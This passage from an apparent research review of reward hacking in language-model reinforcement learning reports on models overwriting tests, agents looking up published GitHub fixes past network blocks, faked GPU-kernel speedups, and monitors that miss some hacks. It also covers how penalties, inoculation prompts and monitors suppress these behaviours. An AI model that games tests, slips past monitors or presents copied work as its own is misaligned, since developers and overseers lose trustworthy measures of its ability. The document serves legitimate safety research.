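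Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, provide better evidence of a real loss. They repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B, ran reinforcement learning, and tested the model on puzzles without the two files, which makes hacking impossible. Two of the three runs without any protection collapsed, and the solve rate fell far below its level before reinforcement learning. A habit of editing tests is a less likely explanation for this drop because there were no tests to edit. However, there were only three runs, and a collapse in training can damage a model in ways that have little to do with hacking.

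Fine-tuning can also make a model more prone to hacking on less exact tasks. *OPD Before RL* (2026), where OPD stands for on-policy distillation, concerns science questions that a language model grades against a list of requirements.

One model first learned from answers a stronger model had written to meet those requirements. During later reinforcement learning, it increasingly claimed to have met them without supplying the content. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a model prepared by on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers. When the judge regraded the flagged answers and gave no credit for mere claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

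### Similar hacking rates, very different ability

Khalifa and colleagues tested their suppression methods on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most prone to hacking. Every run except the one with cleaned data started from the model fine-tuned on the contaminated examples.

| Method | What developers need to know | When they need it | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict warning | What the exploit looks like | When writing the prompt | Fell to zero |
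| Milder warning | What the exploit looks like | When writing the prompt | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | What the exploit looks like | When writing the prompt | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | Whether each answer tampered with the files | Throughout reinforcement learning | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cleaned fine-tuning data | Whether each example is correct | Once, before reinforcement learning | About 78%, the highest |

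The hacking rate can't distinguish these outcomes because an answer that fails doesn't count as a hack. Under the strict warning, the model hacked less than 20% of the time and solved nothing, so more than 80% of its attempts earned no reward from the test.

The milder warning told the model not to modify the test file and to concentrate on the expression. The strict one added capital letters, banned any "tricks", and threatened to invalidate the solution. Khalifa and colleagues don't explain why the strict warning caused a collapse. It may have clashed with the instruction to return both files, since a model that avoids the test file may leave it out and fail the format. Warnings also don't change the reward. A hack that slips through still gets the same reward as a correct answer, so training doesn't favor the correct one.

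Warnings are also unreliable when developers add them only after training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two sliding or stacking puzzles, and some hacking remained even when the prompt forbade it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, prompts that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce hacking either.

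Penalties work differently because they make a correct answer worth more than a hack. Khalifa and colleagues used this rule, leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting:

- 1 if the test passes and the expression is correct
- 1 − p if the test passes but the expression is wrong
- 0 if the test fails

They set the penalty p to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and larger penalties suppressed hacking better. This is partly because GRPO discourages a hack only if its reward, 1 − p, is below the group's average, which happens when the success rate of the honest attempts is higher than 1 − p. More than 75% of honest attempts must therefore succeed when p is 0.25, compared with more than 25% when p is 0.75.

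In the earlier group of two correct answers, two hacks and four failures, a third of honest attempts succeed. The hacks get an advantage of +0.70 when the penalty p is 0.25, +0.30 when it is 0.50 and −0.15 when it is 0.75. Even at the smallest of these penalties, correct answers get a larger advantage than hacks, +1.26, so the model can get better at the puzzles until the average reward exceeds the reward for a hack.

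The penalty doesn't discourage hacking on a puzzle that the model never solves. If a group contains two hacks and six failures, the hacks get an advantage of +1.73 for any p below 1, the same as without a penalty. This is because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The penalty probably succeeded anyway because the puzzles resemble one another, so avoiding the exploit on solvable ones carried over to the rest.

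The rule as written requires the true reward, but Khalifa and colleagues point out that a developer could do without it. In this environment, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has changed the numbers, the target or the test, and a simple file comparison reveals that. The rule gives full reward to a correct answer that also disables the test, while a file comparison would flag it. Wong and colleagues' screening runs suggest that this difference matters, since such answers sustained the habit of replacing tests.

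Cleaning the data gave the best result without any change to the reward. The researchers removed the hacked examples before fine-tuning, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero even though the exploit was still open. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't discover the exploit on its own. Cleaning would probably do much less for Qwen2.5-3B, which does discover it. Cleaning also requires someone to check every example once for correctness, whereas training directly on the true reward would require checking every attempt.

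The comparison covers one model and includes no run trained on the true reward, so it doesn't show how far 78% is from what the same training could have achieved without the exploit.

### Detectors that miss some hacks

Comparing files catches every hack in Countdown-Code, but real detectors have blind spots. Ward and colleagues deliberately gave their detector a blind spot. It caught answers that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed answers that removed only the rule about using each number once or substituted an easier puzzle.

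With a penalty based on this detector, the model stopped replacing the test. Instead, it learned to remove the rule about the numbers, which it did in about 26% of its answers, and the detector flagged none of them. The size of the penalty made little difference.

The researchers' alternative keeps the reward unchanged and controls which parts of the model learn from each answer. They add two small sets of parameters to the model. Answers that the detector flags update only one set, while all other answers update both. After training, the researchers delete the set that learned from the flagged answers. They also train the remaining set on LeetCode problems that have no exploit.

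During training, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers, but deleting the extra parameters brought all kinds of hacking close to zero. In tests where hacking was impossible, the model without those parameters solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than it had before reinforcement learning. Training on the LeetCode problems alone produced only a slight improvement, so most of the gain came from training on the puzzles. A model can therefore learn the task while it is hacking, provided that the hacking is confined to separate parameters.

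Examples of good work can substitute for a hacking detector. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to tell demonstrations from the first model's answers. The first model's reward was the test result multiplied by the estimated probability that its answer was a demonstration. A tampered answer can still pass the test, but it gets little reward if it doesn't resemble the demonstrations. In Countdown-Code, this method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with minimal hacking, whereas ordinary training collapsed into hacking.

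### Why inoculation prompting works

In inoculation prompting, developers ask the model during training for the behavior they want to avoid. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inoculation Prompting* that if a model already hacks because the prompt requests it, training does little to make it hack by default. Once the developers remove the request, the model should mostly go back to honest attempts.

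Their mathematical sketch describes how much of a behavior the model gains under the ordinary prompt:

gain = k × (level that training rewards − level that the inoculation prompt already produces)

The factor k measures how well learning carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose that before training, a model hacks 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time under an inoculation prompt, and that training rewards hacking 90% of the time. If k is 1, training with the inoculation prompt raises hacking under the ordinary prompt by only 10 points, to 15%. Training without it would raise hacking to 90%.

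Requesting a good behavior during training can also keep a model from learning it, which can lower performance. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, while requesting brevity. The model learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they trained it on empathetic and playful answers while requesting playfulness, it learned neither trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. An inoculation prompt should therefore produce the unwanted behavior without also producing the skill that developers want to teach.

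### Fine-tuning on hacked programs

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on programming by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on simple Python problems. Every training solution just returned the visible test's expected answer. The inoculation prompts asked for code that passes this test without solving the problem in general. The researchers measured correctness with two additional hidden tests.

All four inoculation prompts led to more correct solutions and less hacking than fine-tuning without them. Two of them produced a model that solved more problems than it had before training, although all of its training solutions were hacks. All four did so when half of the training solutions were correct.

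Qwen2-7B improved even though its training data contained no real solutions. This version had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers think it learned to do so, along with proper code syntax, from the hacked programs. The improvement may therefore be weak evidence of better problem solving. Mixtral, which could already follow instructions, improved only slightly over the untrained model.

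The method did not significantly reduce performance when the training data contained no bad behavior. This is useful to developers, who often don't know which of their tasks have flaws. In a test with arithmetic questions, however, most of the effective prompts slightly reduced accuracy on the type of question used in training. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

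### The cost during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning uses a fixed set of answers, so an inoculation prompt can't change which answers the model trains on. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that invites hacking produces more hacks. Khalifa and colleagues told their models exactly how to disable the test, and the models did so almost every time during training. If every answer in a group is a successful hack, the rewards are all equal, so the model learns no arithmetic from the puzzle.

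When the researchers tested the model without the instruction, hacking almost disappeared. Lack of practice at solving puzzles would explain why the model then solved fewer of them than it did after training with penalties. That doesn't explain why true reward dropped early on. Some of the hacking might have briefly spread to ordinary prompts.

Wong and colleagues found a similar drop in performance in their LeetCode experiments. In one inoculation prompt, they told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests, and in another they explained that it could define the evaluation function itself. Using both prompts gave the best protection against hacking but reduced programming performance the most. The explicit explanation presumably led the model to hack sooner, so it got less practice at solving problems honestly. Results varied greatly between runs, and in some the model still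 hacked almost all the time after the prompt was removed.

The amount of practice may also explain a result from Ward and colleagues. When every puzzle allowed hacking, inoculation prompting left some hacking in place and produced a weaker puzzle solver than their own method, but it did as well as their method when only half of the puzzles allowed hacking. In that case the model still had to practice solving the other half, whatever the prompt permitted.

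In recontextualization, the model answers an ordinary prompt, and the developers then swap in a prompt that requests the hack before updating the model on that answer. Wichers and colleagues credit Azarbal and colleagues with showing that this can reduce reward hacking. It should also preserve more practice at solving the puzzles than ordinary inoculation prompting does, because the model writes its answers without encouragement to cheat. The correct answers are still paired with the hacking prompt, though, so the skill has to carry over to ordinary use. If k is small, both the hacking and the skill will carry over poorly.

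*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this problem for fine-tuning by using the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted behavior and using other prompts on clean examples. This preserves more of the desired behavior but loses one of the method's main advantages, because developers need to know which examples are clean.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from requesting the bad behavior. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the protection to using any fixed prompt during training and a different one afterward. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse than requests to hack, so the prompt's content must account for much of the effect. In their early experiments, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training, which is a particular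 concern for reinforcement learning runs that last thousands of steps.

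## Software-engineering agents that look up the answer

In the LeetCode and Countdown-Code experiments, models earned reward by tampering with tests or puzzles. An agent that fixes bugs in real software can often do something easier and copy an existing fix, because someone has usually fixed the bug already and published the solution. Hidden tests can't detect this copying, just as they can't detect the use of the leaked solutions that Zhang and colleagues found.

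In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team compared a model trained with a monitor for answer lookups against one trained without it. The monitored model passed fewer tasks overall, but by the team's measure it solved many more of them honestly.

### Where agents find the fix

Each task starts from a pull request, a proposed change to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Qwen team uses accepted requests that address a publicly reported problem. An automated pipeline separates the fix from its tests and returns the project to its state before the fix. The pipeline accepts a task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. The agent then reads the problem report and changes the code, and a script runs the tests.

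Most software projects record their changes with a program called Git. If an agent's copy of the project still contains later changes, the agent can read the fix with a single command. Xiaomi's researchers found this flaw in the official environments for SWE-bench, a popular set of bug-fixing tasks (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). When they trained Qwen3-32B in environments with the flaw, the model increasingly searched for later changes.

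The Qwen team had already removed later changes from its tasks and cut off the network wherever a task didn't need it. But in some tasks, agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, as the team explained in its earlier *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Late in that model's training, agents also used the network to reconnect the cleaned project to GitHub or download a fresh copy. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool such as git or curl. After inspecting attempts by hand, it concluded that the hacking had effectively stopped.

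Rules like this cover only the routes developers have thought of. In the June study, the team reviewed attempts by another model, Qwen-Turbo, and still found agents looking up answers. One worked out which pull request had fixed its bug and requested the changes directly. Another searched GitHub for the exact title of the problem report.

Qwen-Turbo passed 59.99% of its attempts on the training tasks. It searched the project's history in 21.11% of attempts, and 56.55% of these passed, slightly below the overall rate, which suggests that the cleaned history seldom contained anything useful. It retrieved a solution in only 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of these passed. The difference may understate how much copying helps, since agents probably look for a fix more often when a task is hard. Reinforcement learning favors attempts that pass, so even a rare behavior can spread if attempts that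 use it pass more often.

Xiaomi later adopted stricter isolation for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), cutting the task environments off from the network. Its researchers had an agent search for remaining leaks, closed the ones it found, and ran it again. They also added training data meant to discourage hacking and kept auditing the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### A monitor that changes during training

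The Qwen team's monitor reviews the whole attempt, including the agent's commands, network and Git activity, the files it opened and the code it submitted. The monitor lowers the reward if it detects a suspicious way of getting information, such as opening the original pull request.

The team updates the monitor as training proceeds. At regular intervals, the team samples recent attempts, favoring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searches this sample for new shortcuts, and the team adds any recurring ones to the monitor's list.

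The researchers tested the models on three versions of SWE-bench. They counted an attempt that passed the tests as clean if it did not trigger the monitor and as hacked if it did. The raw pass rate is the sum of the two. All figures in the table are percentages of attempts.

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, monitor | Raw, no monitor | Raw, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
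| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 | 77.84 | 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 | 74.49 | 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 | 54.04 | 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 | 68.79 | 61.09 |

On average, the raw pass rate fell by 7.7 percentage points while clean successes rose by 20.3. The pattern was the same on all three benchmarks.

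### How much of the gain is real

The rise in clean successes shows that the monitored model more often solved tasks in an acceptable way. It is weaker evidence that the model got better at fixing bugs, for two reasons.

The same monitor shaped the training and scored the result, which could favor the monitored model. If that model learned a kind of lookup that the monitor misses, its copied fixes count as clean. The monitor's regular updates make this less likely but can't rule it out. False positives also favor the monitored model. If an agent searches for the original fix, finds nothing and then solves the problem itself, its honest solution counts as hacked if the monitor flags the search. The unprotected model would lose many more successes this way, because nothing in its training discouraged such searches.

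The other reason is that the clean score gives the unprotected model no credit for fixes that it looked up but could have written itself. Its true score would be at least 68.79%, well above the monitored model's, if it could have written all the fixes it looked up, and about 40% if it could have written none of them.

The gain disappears if the unprotected model could have solved about 71% of its hacked successes honestly:

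40.22 + 0.71 × 28.57 ≈ 60.5

The corresponding figures are 69% for SWE-bench Verified, 66% for Multilingual and 82% for Pro, so the gain on Pro is the hardest to explain away.

These thresholds are high, but the paper's numbers suggest they are plausible. The unprotected model triggered the monitor in 37.76% of attempts. In the remaining attempts it passed about 65% of the time, slightly more than the monitored model's 61%. If it had hacked easy and hard tasks equally often, it would probably have been about as good at fixing bugs as the monitored model. If it hacked mainly when stuck, the monitored model was probably better.

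The training curves are ambiguous in the same way. Late in the unprotected run, clean successes fell sharply while the raw pass rate could remain high. The model may have been losing skill, or it may have started looking up fixes for bugs it could still have repaired itself.

A test with lookup blocked would help separate these explanations. The paper reports no such test of the monitor, although the team cut off the network in a separate experiment on building whole programs from written specifications. An ideal comparison would also include Qwen-Turbo before reinforcement learning and a version trained with lookup blocked from the start. Even then, a model might reproduce a published fix from its earlier training, which no network restriction can prevent.

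### Tasks whose tests do not match their instructions

The Qwen team also improved performance by removing faulty tasks. Some instructions lacked essential information. One consisted only of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also checked several unmentioned features. Another referred the reader to a private chat channel. In other tasks, the tests were unrelated to the reported problem or required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code.

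The researchers built an agent that reads the instructions, explores the project and judges whether the tests match the request. Compared with human labels, it was better at judging clarity than at judging this match, with F1 scores of about 91% and 81%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.)

They then trained a different version of Qwen-Turbo with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro but left those on Verified about the same. The team didn't divide these scores into clean and hacked successes, so the scores are weaker evidence about genuine performance than the monitor results.

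Removing faulty tasks may also reduce hacking. When tests check for something that isn't in the instructions, an honest attempt almost always fails but a copied fix passes, so a GRPO group of attempts at such a task would reinforce little besides lookup. The researchers found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. Some problems that look too hard for a model may therefore be impossible to solve honestly, and removing them loses no useful practice.

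Dan, Da and colleagues found something similar when they repaired SWE-bench Pro (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). They examined 27 tasks with corrected instructions, including 18 that every agent configuration they tried had failed before the repair. Afterward, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18.

### Closing exploits around a finished agent

Researchers can also close exploits without training the agent any further. These experiments show how much of its success depends on the exploit, but they can't show what the agent would learn in a better environment.

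*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimization and file reconstruction. In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a large log. OpenAI's o3 found a leftover file containing the answers and copied them in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. When Thaman removed the file, the same agent solved the task honestly.

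Thaman hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the scoring code, randomizing intermediate outputs and checking individual steps. Across all models and tasks, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An exploited run can count as a success in this benchmark, so the original 83.2% may include successes that came from exploits. If every exploited run succeeded, the honest success rate rose from 76.7% to 82.0%; if none did, it fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. Honest performance therefore held roughly steady or improved, and the agents could apparently do most of the work they had been avoiding.

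The loss on hard tasks could be larger than the average. When Thaman made the honest solution harder but left the exploits unchanged, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Hardening probably reduces success more on tasks like these, where agents exploit more often because they are struggling.

### Bug-fixing agents without lookup

Several groups have tested already trained bug-fixing agents with answer lookup blocked. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), from the coding company Cursor, reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. Counting those as failures lowers its score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when the researchers removed the project history and restricted network access, it scored 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

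*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Multilingual. A panel of language models judged whether a shortcut had helped produce each success. The researchers also ran the agents with the network blocked and an instruction to work out their own solution. The instruction mattered because blocking the network didn't stop the agents from attempting shortcuts. Without the instruction, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted one in about 90% of runs, whether or not it had network access.

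The Qwen study left open how often an agent could have solved a task without the hack it used, and together these results give a rough answer. The last column of the table estimates this rate by dividing the gain in honest successes when lookup is blocked by the number of successes that had relied on a shortcut. For the three models from Ludwig and colleagues, the blocked score excludes the few successes that still used a shortcut, such as a remembered fix.

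| Agent | Source | Score with lookup open | Successes using a shortcut | Score with lookup blocked | Shortcut successes it could solve honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jain | 87.1% | 54.9% | 73.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ludwig and colleagues | 80.6% | 35.7% | 69.8% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Ludwig and colleagues | 87.7% | 63.9% | 72.1% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Ludwig and colleagues | 89.6% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 76% |

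Dan and colleagues counted more directly and got a similar figure. An agent had copied the published solution in 351 of its successful tasks. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of them (68%).

All five estimates are close to the 71% at which the Qwen team's average gain would disappear. The monitored model's advantage in ability could therefore be much smaller than 20 points, or even zero. However, these finished agents were mostly stronger than Qwen-Turbo, and a weaker agent can probably solve fewer of the tasks it hacks. The unprotected Qwen-Turbo had also spent part of its training learning to look up answers, which may have left it less skilled at fixing bugs.

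Lookup matters less when the answer is hard to find. Ludwig and colleagues also tested the models on DeepSWE, a set of original tasks. Under the standard prompt, one model got useful information from a shortcut in up to 24% of runs, but no model passed the tests using a shortcut in more than 7.7% of runs. With the network off and the instruction added, one model's score rose by 0.3 percentage points, and the other two models' scores fell by 0.6 and 3.5 points.

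The strongest agents also need to look up answers less than they used to. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks with no network access except to the model itself, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. Agents sometimes forged a software package they couldn't download, which the researchers caught by applying each agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project before running the tests.

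### Fake speedups in GPU code

Some of the clearest evidence on the effect of suppressing reward hacking during training comes from models that write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). In KernelBench, a common benchmark, the model receives working code that uses the PyTorch library and has to write a faster version with its own kernels. The reward usually depends on both correctness and speed, and models have found ways to fake each.

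The model in *Kevin* (2025) earned reward by copying the PyTorch code, or by writing a broken kernel that fell back on it. Its developers gave such answers a reward of zero. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the model moved work to parallel queues that the timer didn't measure, so the code only appeared to be faster. The researchers changed the timer to wait for all the queues. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of fake solution, including a kernel that copies the finished result and one that the program never runs.

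In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of blocking some of these fakes during training. They used Qwen3-8B, which had first been trained on GPT-5's solutions. Their check records which kernels run and marks an answer as incorrect if none does. They trained the model with and without this check, keeping everything else the same, and applied the check to both versions in the final evaluation.

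Without the check, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps. With it, the share of answers that were correct and at least as fast as the original kept rising for much longer. The evaluation counted fake kernels as failures, so some of the difference may again reflect cheating by the model trained without the check. But the model trained with the check also improved on its starting point. On KernelBench's second level, the final version, which included further changes to training, produced correct code at least as fast as the original in 46.0% of attempts, up from 8.8% before reinforcement learning. The share that was at least 1.2 times as fast rose from 5.6% to 20.0%.

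The stricter measure is more convincing because a kernel that only copies PyTorch's finished result would still run, and so pass the check. Copying takes extra time, so this trick alone can't make a program 20% faster.

### Honest answers that achieve little

Blocking the fakes didn't immediately produce good kernels. Liu and colleagues found that the model often replaced a trivial part of the calculation and left the slow parts to PyTorch, which they call lazy optimization. In one example, the model's kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU's running time. The share of answers at least as fast as the original kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast leveled off after about 100 steps.

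The reward helps explain why. An incorrect answer earned nothing, while a correct one earned 1 plus its speedup, capped at 3. A correct program no faster than the original therefore earned 2.0, and one 20% faster earned only 2.2. Most of the reward came from writing something correct, so the model had little reason to attempt a harder improvement that might fail.

Liu and colleagues added a bonus equal to the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. The lazy example would earn almost no bonus. In a better solution to the same problem, the model's kernels took up 86.15% of the time, which would earn a bonus of 0.86. The researchers also excluded most answers with a low fraction from the training updates. Together, these changes substantially raised the share of programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast. More stable training alone had not raised the ceiling on that share.

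The speedups also depend on the baseline. On the second level, the larger Dr. Kernel model reached a 1.2-fold speedup in 25.6% of attempts against ordinary PyTorch, but in only 1.9% against code that PyTorch had optimized automatically. The model had learned to write working kernels that beat unoptimized code, but they were seldom much faster than the optimized code.

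## Test suites that accept wrong programs by accident

A model that overwrites a test or looks up a published fix is avoiding the task. Weak tests can also reward a model that attempts the task and gets it wrong. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and none of its tests uses a list with repeated numbers. A program that sorts the list and returns the second number from the end will pass, even though it returns 9 instead of 3 when given 3, 9 and 9.

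A wrong program that passes the tests by accident earns reward through a flaw in the scoring, as deliberate tampering does, but its code doesn't look like cheating, so a monitor for tampering would miss it. The usual remedy is to write better tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that this had almost no effect on the ability of small models.

### Three tests or a hundred

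Zhang trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. In one version of the training, a program earned reward by passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it instead had to pass about 105 tests per task that a later project, MBPP+, had generated automatically. Everything else was the same, including the 400 steps of GRPO and the five random seeds.

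Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison before collecting the data. Zhang also decided in advance to treat the performance loss from the weak tests as acceptable if it was clearly below 1.5 percentage points. The trained models then attempted 292 new problems, and Zhang scored all of their programs with the larger test suites.

The models trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, even though reward during training was 8.37 points higher under the weak tests.

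Both versions of the training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other new problems, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points, the upper bound, would be more than a third of that gain. The best estimate of the loss is only about a tenth of the gain, but the experiment can't rule out a loss that would matter to a developer.

The training was also brief. Zhang's counts work out to about 6,400 programs per run, so the model worked on each task only about three times, writing eight programs each time. That left little opportunity for a flaw in one task's tests to affect what the model learned.

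Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average performance drop stayed below the 1.5-point margin for both models, although Llama's results on the MBPP problems alone were too uncertain to rule out a larger drop.

### How many of the accepted programs were wrong

With the weak tests, about 15% of the programs that earned reward failed the extra tests. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the extra tests contain mistakes too. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The project took the expected answers from a buggy reference solution, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For "Aaa", the right answer is 1, but the test expects 0. Other extra tests used inputs that the task rules out, or stopped correct programs for being slow.

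Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 of these programs from the Qwen runs and confirmed real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The audit's first rules gave 68.84%, but the figure fell as Zhang found more faulty tests. The share was 45.37% for DeepSeek-Coder and 62.78% for Llama, though Zhang checked the Llama programs least closely.

In the Qwen runs, roughly 7% of the rewarded programs had confirmed bugs. The audit also found that the extra tests rejected correct programs on some tasks, so training on them is an imperfect exploit-free baseline. The model could learn little from a task if its correct solutions earned no reward. A suite that neither accepted wrong programs nor rejected correct ones might have produced a larger gain.

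Developers can find most of the weak test suites with little compute before training starts. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task, then calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would reward programs that failed the extra tests during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of the problem.

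### Errors the untrained model already made

The weak tests could have made the model worse. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. If the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests, the share of reward going to wrong programs should have grown. That share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder.

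The untrained models were already making the same mistakes. Zhang chose 11 tasks with recurring accepted errors and identified the typical wrong output for each. On nine of them, this output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. (Two other ways of counting give seven and ten.) The trained models didn't converge on a single wrong program that passed the tests. For the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different. A search for signs of deliberate exploits found none.

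Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded errors the models already made and that training didn't teach new ones. This would explain why better tests changed the training reward so much but had little effect on how well the models solved new problems.

A longer experiment supports this reading. Zhang trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama again for 800 steps, with three seeds for each kind of test, and the errors again didn't grow. The result is fairly firm for DeepSeek-Coder but less certain for Llama, where the experiment had a nearly two-thirds chance of missing a rise of about four points. The longer runs also used the same 250 tasks, so they don't show whether the result holds for others.

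The average could still hide harm on the kinds of problem where weak tests matter most. On 47 new MBPP problems where untrained Qwen tended to make errors that only the extra tests catch, the models trained on stronger tests scored 1.60 points higher. On the other 81, there was almost no difference. However, five problems produced most of this effect, and with DeepSeek-Coder the difference was 1.39 points in the opposite direction. Zhang looked for the pattern only after seeing the data, so it is better treated as a reason to run another experiment than as a finding.

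### Why random errors average out

Earlier research had suggested that models can learn well from an inaccurate verifier, but most of it used random errors, where the verifier may accept a wrong program once and reject it the next time. The errors in Zhang's work are persistent, because the same tests accept the same wrong program every time.

Suppose a model solves a task in half its attempts and otherwise writes one of five wrong programs, A to E, each equally often. One verifier accepts any wrong program with 20% probability. Another always accepts A and always rejects B to E. Both accept every correct program.

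| Program | Share of attempts | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B to E | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two verifiers have the same error rate and give the same average reward. With random errors, the verifier sometimes accepts program A, but over many attempts A's average reward is far below the overall average of 0.6, so training makes it rarer. With the persistent error, A gets the same reward as a correct program on every attempt. Training removes B to E. If A and the correct programs grow in proportion, the model ends up solving the task 83% of the time and writing A the other 17%, so the verifier accepts all its remaining wrong answers.

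In this example, program A makes up a sixth of all rewarded programs both before and after training. The share in Zhang's runs was similarly flat. A flat share means that training didn't favor the errors over correct programs, but the errors may still have done harm, since better tests would have let the model learn to avoid A. However, Zhang found that better tests brought little benefit on new problems.

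### How much random error a model can tolerate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO. They describe a verifier by a single number:

J = (chance of accepting a correct answer) − (chance of accepting a wrong answer)

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore pushes the model toward correct answers whenever J is positive, though random errors slow it down, and toward wrong answers when J is negative.

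One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with randomly changed test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
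| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction near a J of 0, as the theory predicts. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up, and a developer with a fixed budget would get a weaker model from it. At the same J, accepting wrong answers reduced the gain from training more than rejecting correct ones did. When the verifier accepted 70% of wrong answers, the model gained less than a quarter as much as it did with perfect verdicts.

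*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found smaller losses with Qwen3-8B on MBPP. Its main experiment reversed all the test results in some groups of answers, which reverses the sign of every advantage in those groups. If 20% of groups are reversed, the average update still points the right way, with 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its normal strength. Average scores stayed within one point of error-free training with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about two points at 30%. However, the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points.

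Errors in individual answers did more damage. Independently reversing the results for 10% of answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Such errors change which answers in a group look better than others, while reversing results by whole group either leaves the comparison intact or reverses it completely. Real errors may fall between these cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a real verifier's errors tend to occur together within a group, although this may partly reflect some problems being harder than others.

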